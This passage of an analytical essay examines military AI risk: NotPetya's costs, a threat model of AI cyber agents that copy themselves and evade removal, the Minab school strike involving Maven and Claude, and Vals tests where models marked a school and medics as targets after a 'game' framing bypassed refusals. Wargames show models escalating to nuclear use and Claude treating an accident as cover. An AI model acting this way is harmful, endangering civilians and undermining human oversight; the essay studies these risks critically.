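| WPP | 15 | Costs before insurance |
| Total | 1,817 | |

Even these figures depend on what a company chose to count. Merck reported lost sales of $260 million for 2017 and $150 million for 2018, but it claimed more than $1.4 billion from its insurers (K&L Gates, *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders*, 2023). Maersk first estimated that the attack cost it $200 million to $300 million (Los Angeles Times, *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations*, 2017). It later raised the lower figure to $250 million, and some of its staff suspected that the true cost was higher.

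The usual estimate of the worldwide loss from NotPetya is $10 billion. Steinberg and colleagues attribute this figure to a White House assessment but give no method, and there seems to be no published breakdown. The White House publicly cited only "billions of dollars in damage", in a statement quoted by Insurance Journal (2018). The Australian statement put the damage to international businesses at hundreds of millions. In 2020 an FBI official repeated the $10 billion figure and said the loss was shared among 300 victims, according to Ward, a reporter for TribLive.

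Writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker who studies cyber losses, could trace about $4.9 billion in losses from NotPetya. That total includes $1.7 billion for Merck, based on insurance data, $1 billion for FedEx, and $560 million for Ukraine. Johansmeyer's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* traces the Ukrainian figure to a finance minister's "boldest assumption" of 0.5 percent of GDP. He thought the real figure might be as low as $200 million. With the lower figures in the table, the $4.9 billion total falls to about $3.2 billion.

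Losses further down the supply chain could explain the gap between the direct losses and the White House's $10 billion figure. Crosignani and colleagues estimated that customers of the companies NotPetya hit lost another $7.3 billion in profits. Adding the direct losses gives $9.1 billion, but this may be close to $10 billion only by coincidence, since nobody has published what the White House counted. Such estimates also vary widely. MLex's *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers* reported about twice as much in customer losses, apparently from an earlier version of the same study. A total of several billion dollars is well supported, and $10 billion is plausible but unverified.

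### Was it an act of war?

Merck held 26 property insurance policies that covered "all risks" with listed exceptions, including loss caused by "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. The insurers' consultants concluded that Russia was very probably behind NotPetya, and most of the insurers refused to pay. When the appeal reached court in 2023, many insurers had settled, and the rest were contesting about $699 million of coverage.

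The insurers argued that "hostile" covered any act of ill will by a state. The judges held instead that the exclusion required military action and did not cover an attack on a civilian maker of accounting software, whoever ordered it. In an older case they reviewed, a military flare had drifted onto a milk plant near Saigon during the Vietnam War and burned it. The court in that case applied a war exclusion because the flare belonged to a military operation.

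NotPetya may also have been an attack on an enemy that spread to bystanders. The New Jersey judges described it as "wholly outside the context of any armed conflict or military objective", which is hard to reconcile with the fighting between Russia and Ukraine at the time. The trial judge reasoned more convincingly that insurers knew states carried out cyberattacks but had left the old wording unchanged, so Merck could reasonably read it as meaning traditional warfare.

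The judges ruled on the meaning of an insurance contract. They did not decide whether Russia was responsible for NotPetya, and they declined to say which cyberattacks a war exclusion might cover. Insurers have since begun rewriting the exclusions.

### Few known injuries, and an uncertain intention

NotPetya ranks as an incident when measured by deaths. The New Jersey court wrote that there was no evidence of bodily injury or death. But the attack endangered patients. Heritage Valley, the Pennsylvania hospital group, lost critical systems for heart care, radiology and surgery for about a week. A delayed scan or operation could have harmed someone without anyone connecting the harm to the software.

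The attackers' intention is harder to establish. Crosignani and colleagues say that the attack spread "inadvertently" beyond its target. The British government blamed an "indiscriminate design", which suggests recklessness. Steinberg and colleagues think that Russia meant to punish foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine. The choice of tax software fits this view, because it reached almost anyone who traded there. But the view does not explain the damage to Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft and a steelmaker. Most likely, the attackers wanted to hurt Ukraine, didn't mind hurting foreign firms there, and lost control of how much further the malware spread. If they intended all the damage to other countries, NotPetya would be mostly a deliberate attack, and only the harm to Russia would count as an accident.

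The attack also did not escalate. It damaged companies in several NATO countries, but Johansmeyer points out that victims outside the Russia-Ukraine conflict did not respond publicly in any meaningful way. He concludes that runaway code may be less of a threat than many people believe. He has a good case for NotPetya itself, since the loss was small relative to the economies that absorbed it. His case is weaker for runaway code in general, because NotPetya could not adapt when a defence stopped it, and Maersk's recovery depended on a power cut in Ghana.

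### Dubber and Lazar's argument about AI agents

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) discusses AI systems that could adapt as they plan and carry out cyber operations without human direction. Dubber and Lazar define a catastrophe as an event of low or unknown probability with enormous losses, and place the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at the lower end of that scale.

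They argue first that states have reasons to build such agents. A state could coerce a rival by threatening its electricity, water or fuel. An agent that retaliated automatically if its government were destroyed would be a cheaper counterpart to Perimeter, the Soviet system for launching missiles after a first strike. Competition could push states to deploy agents before testing them properly.

The second part of the argument is that an agent could be harder to stop than a drone if its owner lost control. A drone would stop when it ran out of fuel or ammunition, but an agent could copy itself to other computers, divide its work among machines in different countries, and store each part in several places. If defenders found one part, the others could replace it. Dubber and Lazar conclude that defenders might never be certain they had removed it all.

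Dubber and Lazar concede that there is no public evidence of anyone deploying such an agent. In 2025, AI tools could already help with most stages of an attack, but they were weakest at pursuing a mission to its end without guidance. AI agents had been solving hacking puzzles in contests since 2016, but Dubber and Lazar accept that such orderly tests are a poor guide to real networks. They think the gap in autonomy could close if AI systems keep managing longer and longer tasks.

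### Computing power

NotPetya took up a few hundred kilobytes and ran on ordinary office computers. A capable AI model is far larger and needs specialised chips to run at a useful speed. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, a 500-gigabyte model would take about 11 hours to transfer, compared with 0.04 seconds for a 500-kilobyte program.

Dubber and Lazar answer that an agent could put full copies only on powerful machines and leave small programs elsewhere to restore contact. It could also split the model across many computers. They admit that slow connections would limit the agent's speed and ability to hide, though smaller, more efficient models would help. They think this is an engineering problem that well-funded states could solve within a few years.

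Their answer makes such an agent more plausible and easier to fight. If only large computing centres can run the full model, defenders have far fewer places to search than the "billions of potentially vulnerable devices" that Dubber and Lazar mention. The small programs left behind could still do harm, as NotPetya did, but could not plan.

### Detection

Dubber and Lazar list four breaches in which attackers moved hundreds of gigabytes before anyone caught them. These cases show that a model's files could leave a network unseen. They are weaker evidence that a running model could stay hidden, because a thief needs to move the data only once, while a running model has to keep using someone else's chips, electricity and network connections. It could avoid notice by working slowly and rarely, but it would then lose much of the speed that made NotPetya so hard to stop.

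Defenders may not need to find every copy of a malicious program. Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days without clearing NotPetya from the rest of the world. An agent that kept finding new ways back in would make this much harder. A power company's recovery would depend on whether it could keep its own controls clean, or run them by hand, while copies survived elsewhere.

### Defenders' AI

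Defenders can also use AI to look for unusual activity, find flaws before attackers do and lure attacking agents into decoy systems. Dubber and Lazar recommend research on several of these defences but do not estimate how well they would work against the agents they fear. Defenders have the advantage of knowing what their own networks normally do, and they can disconnect machines.

NotPetya shows why relying on that advantage is risky. The fix for the Windows flaw existed before the attack, and Maersk's managers knew their network was weak. AI might find such problems sooner, but someone would still have to pay for the repairs and interrupt normal work to make them. A small water utility may leave a flaw open for years that a large bank might fix promptly.

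## The strike on a school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. American targeting files still listed the building as part of a naval base, although a wall had separated the two for about ten years. The problem had been recorded years earlier but never fixed, as with Maersk's weak network before NotPetya.

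An AI-based decision support system called Maven helped put the site on the first day's target list. People then approved the target and launched the missiles.

Most of the evidence about the causes comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. Their account appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon has not published the investigation, so outsiders cannot check the officials' account against the documents.

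Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. President Trump suggested early on that Iran was to blame, and in July he said that no one might ever be able to say what happened.

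### The death toll

The figure of 123 children comes from reporting on the Pentagon investigation. Minab's general prosecutor gave a slightly different and more detailed count in April, reproduced in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). His total of 156 comprised 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and the unborn child of a teacher. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*, Amnesty International reported the same totals but relied on Iranian data that nobody could verify independently.

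Other totals are higher. Military Times reports at least 168 dead, citing UN and Iranian officials. *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), published by Iran's state broadcaster PressTV, still gave 168 in July. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* puts the toll at over 170. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) gave the highest figure in March, 168 students and 14 teachers. This may be a mistake, since other sources give 168 as the total for everyone killed. The prosecutor's itemised list is the most useful count, but it comes from one side in the war.

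### An old entry in a database

The school building once stood inside a compound belonging to the navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. A wall separating the school from the rest of the compound was built between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty's analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times. By 2017 the school had its own entrances, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school had a website and was active on social media. The naval base was still in use less than 100 yards away.

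An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the military's main intelligence database, which planners use to develop targets. Analysts reviewed the building again in later years, Zee News reports, but the old description stayed in the main database. Before the war, U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency to create the coordinates for the strike.

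CNN's sources said senior commanders had ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on possible targets for the sake of "expediency", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In Bloomberg's account, the analyst's note never reached the planners. Both accounts could be true if the warnings were about old entries in general and did not mention Minab. The difference matters for judging the commanders, because someone who knows a file may be years out of date has a strong reason to check it before firing.

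### More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first blow, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Staff had more time than that to examine each target, because many people worked on the list in parallel and began before the war. Even so, the officials told Bloomberg that the order had shortened the time for finalising targets. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to a White House count cited by the Arms Control Association. That averages about 342 a day, roughly a third of the first day's total.

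Every target passes through the military's kill chain, a series of steps that has traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. If these six groups all rely on the same database entry, their agreement is little evidence that the entry is correct, just as two Patriot radars running similar software could make the same error about one jet. To find a mistake in the entry, someone needed to look at a recent image or search for the school online.

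Specialist teams used to do this kind of checking. Civilian harm mitigation teams map where civilians live and work, estimate how many are present and suggest ways to attack that are less dangerous to them. The Biden administration expanded these teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon cut the combined staff of several teams by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

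Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed the cuts and a decision to leave the teams out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and the officials did not know whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

Even the old staffing level might not have been enough. If each target took one hour to review, a thousand targets would keep one person busy for 25 working weeks, or ten people for two and a half. A full team would have needed to start early or choose which targets to examine. A building beside a residential area, with a file that nobody had updated for years, would have been a sensible choice.

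### What Maven does

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to speed up its use of big data and machine learning, according to the Belfer Center. Palantir, an American data company, makes today's Maven Smart System and holds a $1.3 billion contract for it. The software combines more than 150 sources of data, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, in a single display. It can also classify possible targets, recommend weapons and assemble strike plans.

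Staff used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets and checking that each one served the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven helped them do much of this work in minutes. The Minab site was still labelled in the system as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the resulting recommendations included it among the targets for the first day. The Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list of priorities, so the old label probably counted in favour of striking the site.

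Military Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures justify caution about automatic recognition, but recognition errors probably do not explain the Minab strike, because the building was already in the database under the wrong description and the software did not have to recognise it in an image.

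### The language model inside Maven

According to press accounts, Maven also included Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, at the start of the war. Military Times reports that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. The Decoder's *The US Military Used AI to Pick Thousands of Targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts are unofficial and do not show what, if anything, Claude did with the Minab entry.

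If Claude ranked the site highly because the file described it as a naval facility, it passed on an existing error. A draft legal justification could have done more damage, because a lawyer short of time might have read a fluent argument for the strike as independent support, even though it rested on the same wrong entry. There is no evidence that this happened at Minab.

Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out earlier in 2026, partly over the terms on which the military could use Anthropic's models. The Pentagon has since removed the company's models from its platforms, with exceptions for some intelligence work, according to a BBC report cited in NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*.

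### Who or what was at fault

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg listed overreliance on AI as one cause among several. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. They may have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the data were sound, which would be a form of automation bias that Kahn and colleagues call an error of omission. It is fairer to blame the command for this than a junior officer with a few minutes per target, because the command had years to connect the two databases.

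Palantir's spokesperson responded that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed the software had caused the error. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but added that users of such tools often come to expect things the contract does not promise. After the strike, Palantir built a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said the feature had already caught some anomalies. The lack of this feature in February was not a malfunction, but the company and the Pentagon could presumably have added it before the war.

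Military Times reports that former military officials blamed people instead of AI, because people had compiled and maintained the outdated data. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes partly autonomous drones, had no inside knowledge of the strike but thought the missiles had almost certainly flown to the coordinates they were given.

These explanations are mostly compatible. All of them involve old data, and no published account shows that Maven malfunctioned. People who blame AI and people who blame humans are largely describing the same event, in which staff trusted software to find a mistake that other staff had left in the database. Automation probably contributed most by helping a limited staff prepare a very long list of targets quickly.

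The outcome without Maven is harder to judge. The wrong entry would still have been in the database, and planners who wanted to cripple the Guard's navy might have chosen the site anyway. Working by hand, they would probably have had a shorter target list or needed to start earlier, and either could have given someone time to check a recent photograph. But if they had worked by hand on the same compressed schedule, they might also have made more errors.

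A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both at Minab and at Lamerd, where another strike on the same day killed 22 people, Hindustan Times reports. The mission wrote that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The White House dismissed the findings and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

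The mission is not a court, and its report is not binding. The report's reasoning does not depend on how much AI contributed, because the people who attack a target have the duty to verify it. Evidence that they had left the checking to software might even weaken their legal position.

### The missing Pentagon report

The Pentagon's investigation began in March, under a general from outside Central Command. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to CNN's sources, but officials then wanted to examine the older mistakes too. The same sources said nobody had ordered, as of early July, the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One source said this review could not take place at the same time as the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a similar review contradicted Trump's claims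 about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites.

By the autumn, officials described the investigation as nearly complete. In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that the report would not come out before the 3 November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House and Senate each drafted provisions to force the report's release. Later in November, a Pentagon official again declined to discuss Minab, citing an ongoing investigation. By early December, there was no sign that the report had come out.

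### Israel's Lavender system

The closest comparison is Lavender, a system the Israeli military has used in Gaza. Davis Vanguard's *Automated Warfare Raises Alarms Over AI-Driven Targeting in Gaza* (2025) reports that Human Rights Watch described it as using machine learning to score each resident's likelihood of belonging to an armed group. One officer told The Guardian that he spent 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day, and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

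At that rate, checking 60 targets would take 20 minutes. If the officer's account is right, he had enough hours in the working day for longer checks, although he may have had other duties.

The Israeli military replied that being listed in the Lavender database is not enough to make someone a target, and that AI is never the sole basis for an attack. It also told the Associated Press that its analysts examine targets independently (*As Israel uses US-made AI models in war, concerns arise*). *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an article from the British defence research institute RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot determine what the systems do unless Israel gives them full access.

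At Minab, people had left a wrong label in a database, and software helped pass it on. If Lavender gives a civilian a high score, the error starts in the software, and an officer has to find it. In both cases, a person who sees only the finished entry may have little reason to reject it.

### The Vals AI tests

Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (November 2026), by Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov, describes an experiment that partly addresses whether a newer AI model with up-to-date photographs could have recognised the school. Vals is a San Francisco company that tests AI models, and its customers include parts of the U.S. government. Jaff and Ozerov tested 14 models, mostly to see whether they would refuse to help with targeting. The detailed figures here come from press reports on the study.

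The Minab test used real satellite images from 2024 and 2025, in which the wall is visible. The researchers asked each model 32 times to identify military targets, either by drawing boxes or by giving coordinates, and sometimes limited it to three targets. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, they counted the school as selected if a box covered it or a point fell within its outline. They also repeated the test after telling the models that the task was part of a game. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* reports the results below.

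| Model | Company | School selected, plain request | School selected, "game" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 69% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 41% | 44% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 34% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 31% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 0% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 0% | 28% |

With 32 trials, one extra selection changes a result by about three percentage points, so the small differences mean little. Zero selections in 32 trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about 9 percent, by the same formula used for the nuclear false alarms. The trials also repeated questions about a few images, which reveals less than asking about 32 different places would.

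OpenAI's models probably scored zero because they usually declined to mark targets when asked plainly. They seem to have complied when told it was a game. If they had recognised the school, they should have left it unmarked in the game as well. The scores for plain requests therefore reflect both the models' willingness to help and their ability to tell a school from a base.

Models' willingness to pick targets also changed between versions. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6 percent of its responses to satellite images, compared with 92 percent for Opus 5.5. Over a similar period, the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44 to 13 percent. Jaff and Ozerov link Anthropic's change to a rewritten set of principles for Claude, published in January 2026, which left out an earlier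 emphasis on peacefulness. That is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate one cause.

Another test used real drone footage and computer-generated battlefield scenes resembling Ukraine, seen from about 200 drone camera positions. Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71 percent of responses to plain requests. GPT-6 Astra did so in 6 percent, but in 92 percent when told it was a game. Marking a target is not always an error, but in some images models marked ambulances, medical staff and surrendering soldiers.

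A third test lasted more than 30 rounds. Whenever a model reported a person in an image, the next image showed the same place after a strike, with craters and bodies. GPT-6 Astra stopped cooperating in the seventh round and Opus 5.5 in the eighteenth, while five models continued to the end.

No safety filter blocked any of the requests. Two months earlier, Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) had described a new classifier, a program that detects misuse, as a necessary protection. Anthropic told reporters that the examples in the Vals study clearly broke its rules and that it was building further safeguards. It also said that current AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI said it was also developing more protections.

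The experiment provides little evidence about the strike itself. Reuters reported the release of Opus 5.5 in September 2026, nearly seven months after the strike. Jaff and Ozerov tested commercial models and had no access to the versions made for governments. They also left out legal checks, military procedure and human review. According to UA.News' *Vals finds AI can label civilians as targets*, the models usually refused when asked to decide on a strike, and they are too slow to guide a drone in real time.

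The results are more relevant to the repair Palantir has made since. Fresh images alone would not have been enough for Opus 5.5, which usually marked the school as a target even though the wall was visible. But Jaff and Ozerov asked the models to find targets, while Palantir's new feature looks for reasons to reject one. A model that marks a building when asked to find targets might still notice the playground if asked what could be wrong with the target, but Vals did not test this.

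## Language models in a crisis

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly stated that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst who produced the report had relied on a chatbot, a program that answers questions using a language model. Such a model learns which words are likely to follow others from vast amounts of text, and it can produce a false statement (a "hallucination") as fluently as a true one. The chatbot generated the error about the ship, whereas the software used at Minab passed on a mistake that people had left in a database.

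Officials discovered the error before anyone boarded, so the incident was a near miss. Researchers have also studied a different danger, that a language model asked to manage a crisis might recommend or choose violence. Their evidence comes from simulations.

### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, first reported the incident. The following account comes from Israel National News's summary of the article. The original intelligence came from U.S. Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii and concerned the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. A Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot to assess it. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to write up this conclusion in the usual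 format of an intelligence report and sent it out across the military. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the report more closely and found out how the analyst had produced it.

The whole account depends on anonymous sources, and some details have more support than others. The passage of CNN's text quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) gives the number of sources for each claim:

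| Claim | Sources |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two of those four |
| Military aircraft were already in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding party |
| The report was "entirely false" | One |
| The report "almost started a war" | The same one |

Some later coverage blurred these differences. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* attributes the accounts of the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources. The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo* says the cargo was heading for Iran, but NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* reports that CNN did not specify the ship's destination.

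The claim about a war is one person's judgement of what might have happened next. War would have required officials to go ahead with the boarding, someone to open fire or the Chinese government to respond with force, and both governments to let the fighting grow. The boarding could also have ended with an apology and an angry diplomatic note. Still, sending armed troops onto a Chinese ship during another war because of a clerical mistake would have been dangerous.

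The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions, and later coverage repeated CNN's account without adding an official one. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so it is hard to judge how serious the chatbot's error was. An experienced analyst might have made the same mistake if the cargo was a metal or machine part with both civilian and nuclear uses, but the error was much worse if the cargo was ordinary freight.

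It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official told CNN that the difference is small because the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

### Why the report looked reliable

Ynetnews points out that military decision-makers are used to treating a standard intelligence report as a reliable source. This habit makes sense when people write the reports, because an analyst who fills in each part by hand must at least read the sources and describe how well they support the conclusion. A report in the standard format is therefore some evidence that someone has done this work.

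A language model can produce the same headings and confident phrasing in seconds, whether or not anyone has done the work. The analyst's second use of AI added no evidence about the cargo, but it made weak evidence look like a normal intelligence report. An officer who had seen the original question and the chatbot's answer would have had an obvious reason to check the manifest. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, the officials who received the finished version treated it as regular intelligence.

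The chatbot may have made the problem worse by mixing sources. A reader who learned that the report drew on secret intercepts could easily have assumed that someone had been overheard discussing nuclear parts. But the intercepts may not have mentioned nuclear parts, since the chatbot could have introduced the idea itself.

When carefully checked reports and those based on unchecked chatbot answers share a format, readers cannot tell which are more likely to be wrong. Suppose an office sends out 100 reports, and analysts check 80 of them carefully and base the other 20 on unchecked chatbot answers. If 5 percent of the careful reports and 40 percent of the unchecked ones are wrong, 4 careful reports and 8 unchecked ones will contain errors, so a fifth of the reports will account for two thirds of the faulty ones. A label showing how the analyst made each report would let readers examine those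 20 first. Without labels, they have to check everything or trust everything. These figures are invented, and nobody has published the real error rates.

The analyst's mistake looks like what Kahn and colleagues call an error of commission, a form of automation bias, because the analyst could have checked the manifest. The officers who prepared the boarding are harder to blame, because they trusted what appeared to be a colleague's work and apparently had no sign that a chatbot was involved.

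Several conditions made such a mistake more likely. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy for giving three million military and civilian staff access to AI models at every classification level. Different parts of the government use different tools and have no common standard for verifying the results. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, some officials told CNN that the technology was putting analysts under pressure to work faster, and several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust it without enough scrutiny. One source said that hallucinations had also occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, but gave no number.

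Without a chatbot, the analyst might have written that the cargo was unidentified, or might have spent days reaching the same wrong answer. Another of CNN's sources said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster". That speed is a risk because it gives other people less time to object.

### The first wargames

The chatbot gave people a false fact, and they decided how to respond. Researchers use wargames, simulations in which players act for countries in a conflict, to study what a model does when it makes the decisions.

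Later studies build on a simulation designed by Rivera and colleagues (2024), which *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes in detail. One language model played all eight countries, each with its own history and aims. On each of 14 simulated days, the countries chose from 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to nuclear attack. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation. Rivera's team tested five models: GPT-4, an unrefined version called GPT-4-Base, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2. They started from either a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, and ran each simulation ten times.

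All five models were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes nuclear, and to arms races. None had calmed the situation by the end of a simulation. Rivera's team found no pattern that predicted when a model would escalate. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only model not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers retrain it to favour the highly rated ones. This suggests that ordinary commercial training reduces escalation without eliminating it, although one model without that training is little evidence.

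Jensen and colleagues asked seven models about 400 situations and had them choose from fixed sets of answers. A small version of Llama 3.1 escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models' advice also depended on which country they were playing, and was most aggressive for the United States and Britain.

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how people would have played. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in the same imagined crisis between the United States and China. According to the summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were easily swayed by how the scenario was framed, and failed to respond sensibly to differences between opponents. Like the models, the experts had nothing real at stake, so their choices are more useful for judging how a model plays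 than for predicting what a president would do.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate game with the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and privately chose a real one, which could be different. Both sides moved at once. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models were given descriptions of them but not the numbers Payne used to rank their severity. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, to represent an accident or an unauthorised act, and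 told only the player whose action had changed.

Payne reports his results as percentages. They correspond to the following counts if each model made 14 appearances, with a game against itself counting as two:

| Model | Nuclear alerts or displays | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
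| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Tactical nuclear weapons are for use against forces in battle, while strategic ones threaten an enemy's homeland. In 95 percent of games, both sides at least put nuclear forces on alert or displayed them, whether or not they went on to use them. Models used tactical weapons less often, in 32 of 42 appearances (76 percent).

Only one of the three all-out wars was deliberate. Gemini chose it by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. In the other two, the accident rule escalated GPT-5.2's choice to all-out war, from a final nuclear warning in one case and a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes in the other. Some of Payne's footnotes describe these two wars as GPT-5.2's own choices, but his main text makes clear that they were not. The accident rule does not fully excuse GPT-5.2, because the campaign of tactical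 strikes it chose would already have been a nuclear war.

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position. Nuclear threats and attacks rarely made the other side back down. Opponents reduced their level of force after 25 percent of nuclear-level actions, and after 18 percent of those that reached tactical nuclear use.

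GPT-5.2 played very differently under a deadline. In its six games with no fixed end, it lost all four against other models and used tactical nuclear weapons in only one game. With a time limit, it won six of eight games and used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight. In one game about the survival of a regime, it showed restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini cited this record when it forecast a conventional attack on the next turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose a tactical nuclear campaign, describing the strikes as "strictly limited to military targets".

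Payne's most useful conclusion is probably that a model which looks safe in one time frame may be dangerous in another, so safety tests should vary the deadline. He acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios could explain some of the change in behavior.

The number of games is also small. Claude never started an all-out war in 14 appearances, but by the formula used for the nuclear false alarms, that record is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19 percent. Two of the 14 appearances came from one game in which Claude played itself, which weakens the evidence further.

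Accidents occurred in 86 percent of games, and the models did not always try to limit the damage. In one game, Claude reasoned that an accidental escalation could cover for deliberate nuclear posturing, because the opponent did not know it was an accident. The models in Payne's games saw only the other side's action, while officers in the real false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had sensor data that could show a warning was wrong.

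### Simple ways to reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter argue that earlier studies caused too much alarm because the researchers did little to guide the models. Elbaum and Panter repeated Rivera's game from the neutral start, changing only what a user without technical training could change. Their model, Mistral-7B, was much smaller than those in Rivera's tests and had less training against harmful output.

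One change was to the temperature, which controls randomness. At a low temperature, a model almost always picks the word it rates most likely to come next, and it picks less likely words more often as the temperature rises. The other change added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800. One version summarised research on how conflicts escalate. Two others told the model to write private notes before acting, one about balancing its aims against the risks and the other about ways to de-escalate.

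| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Notes on aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Notes on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

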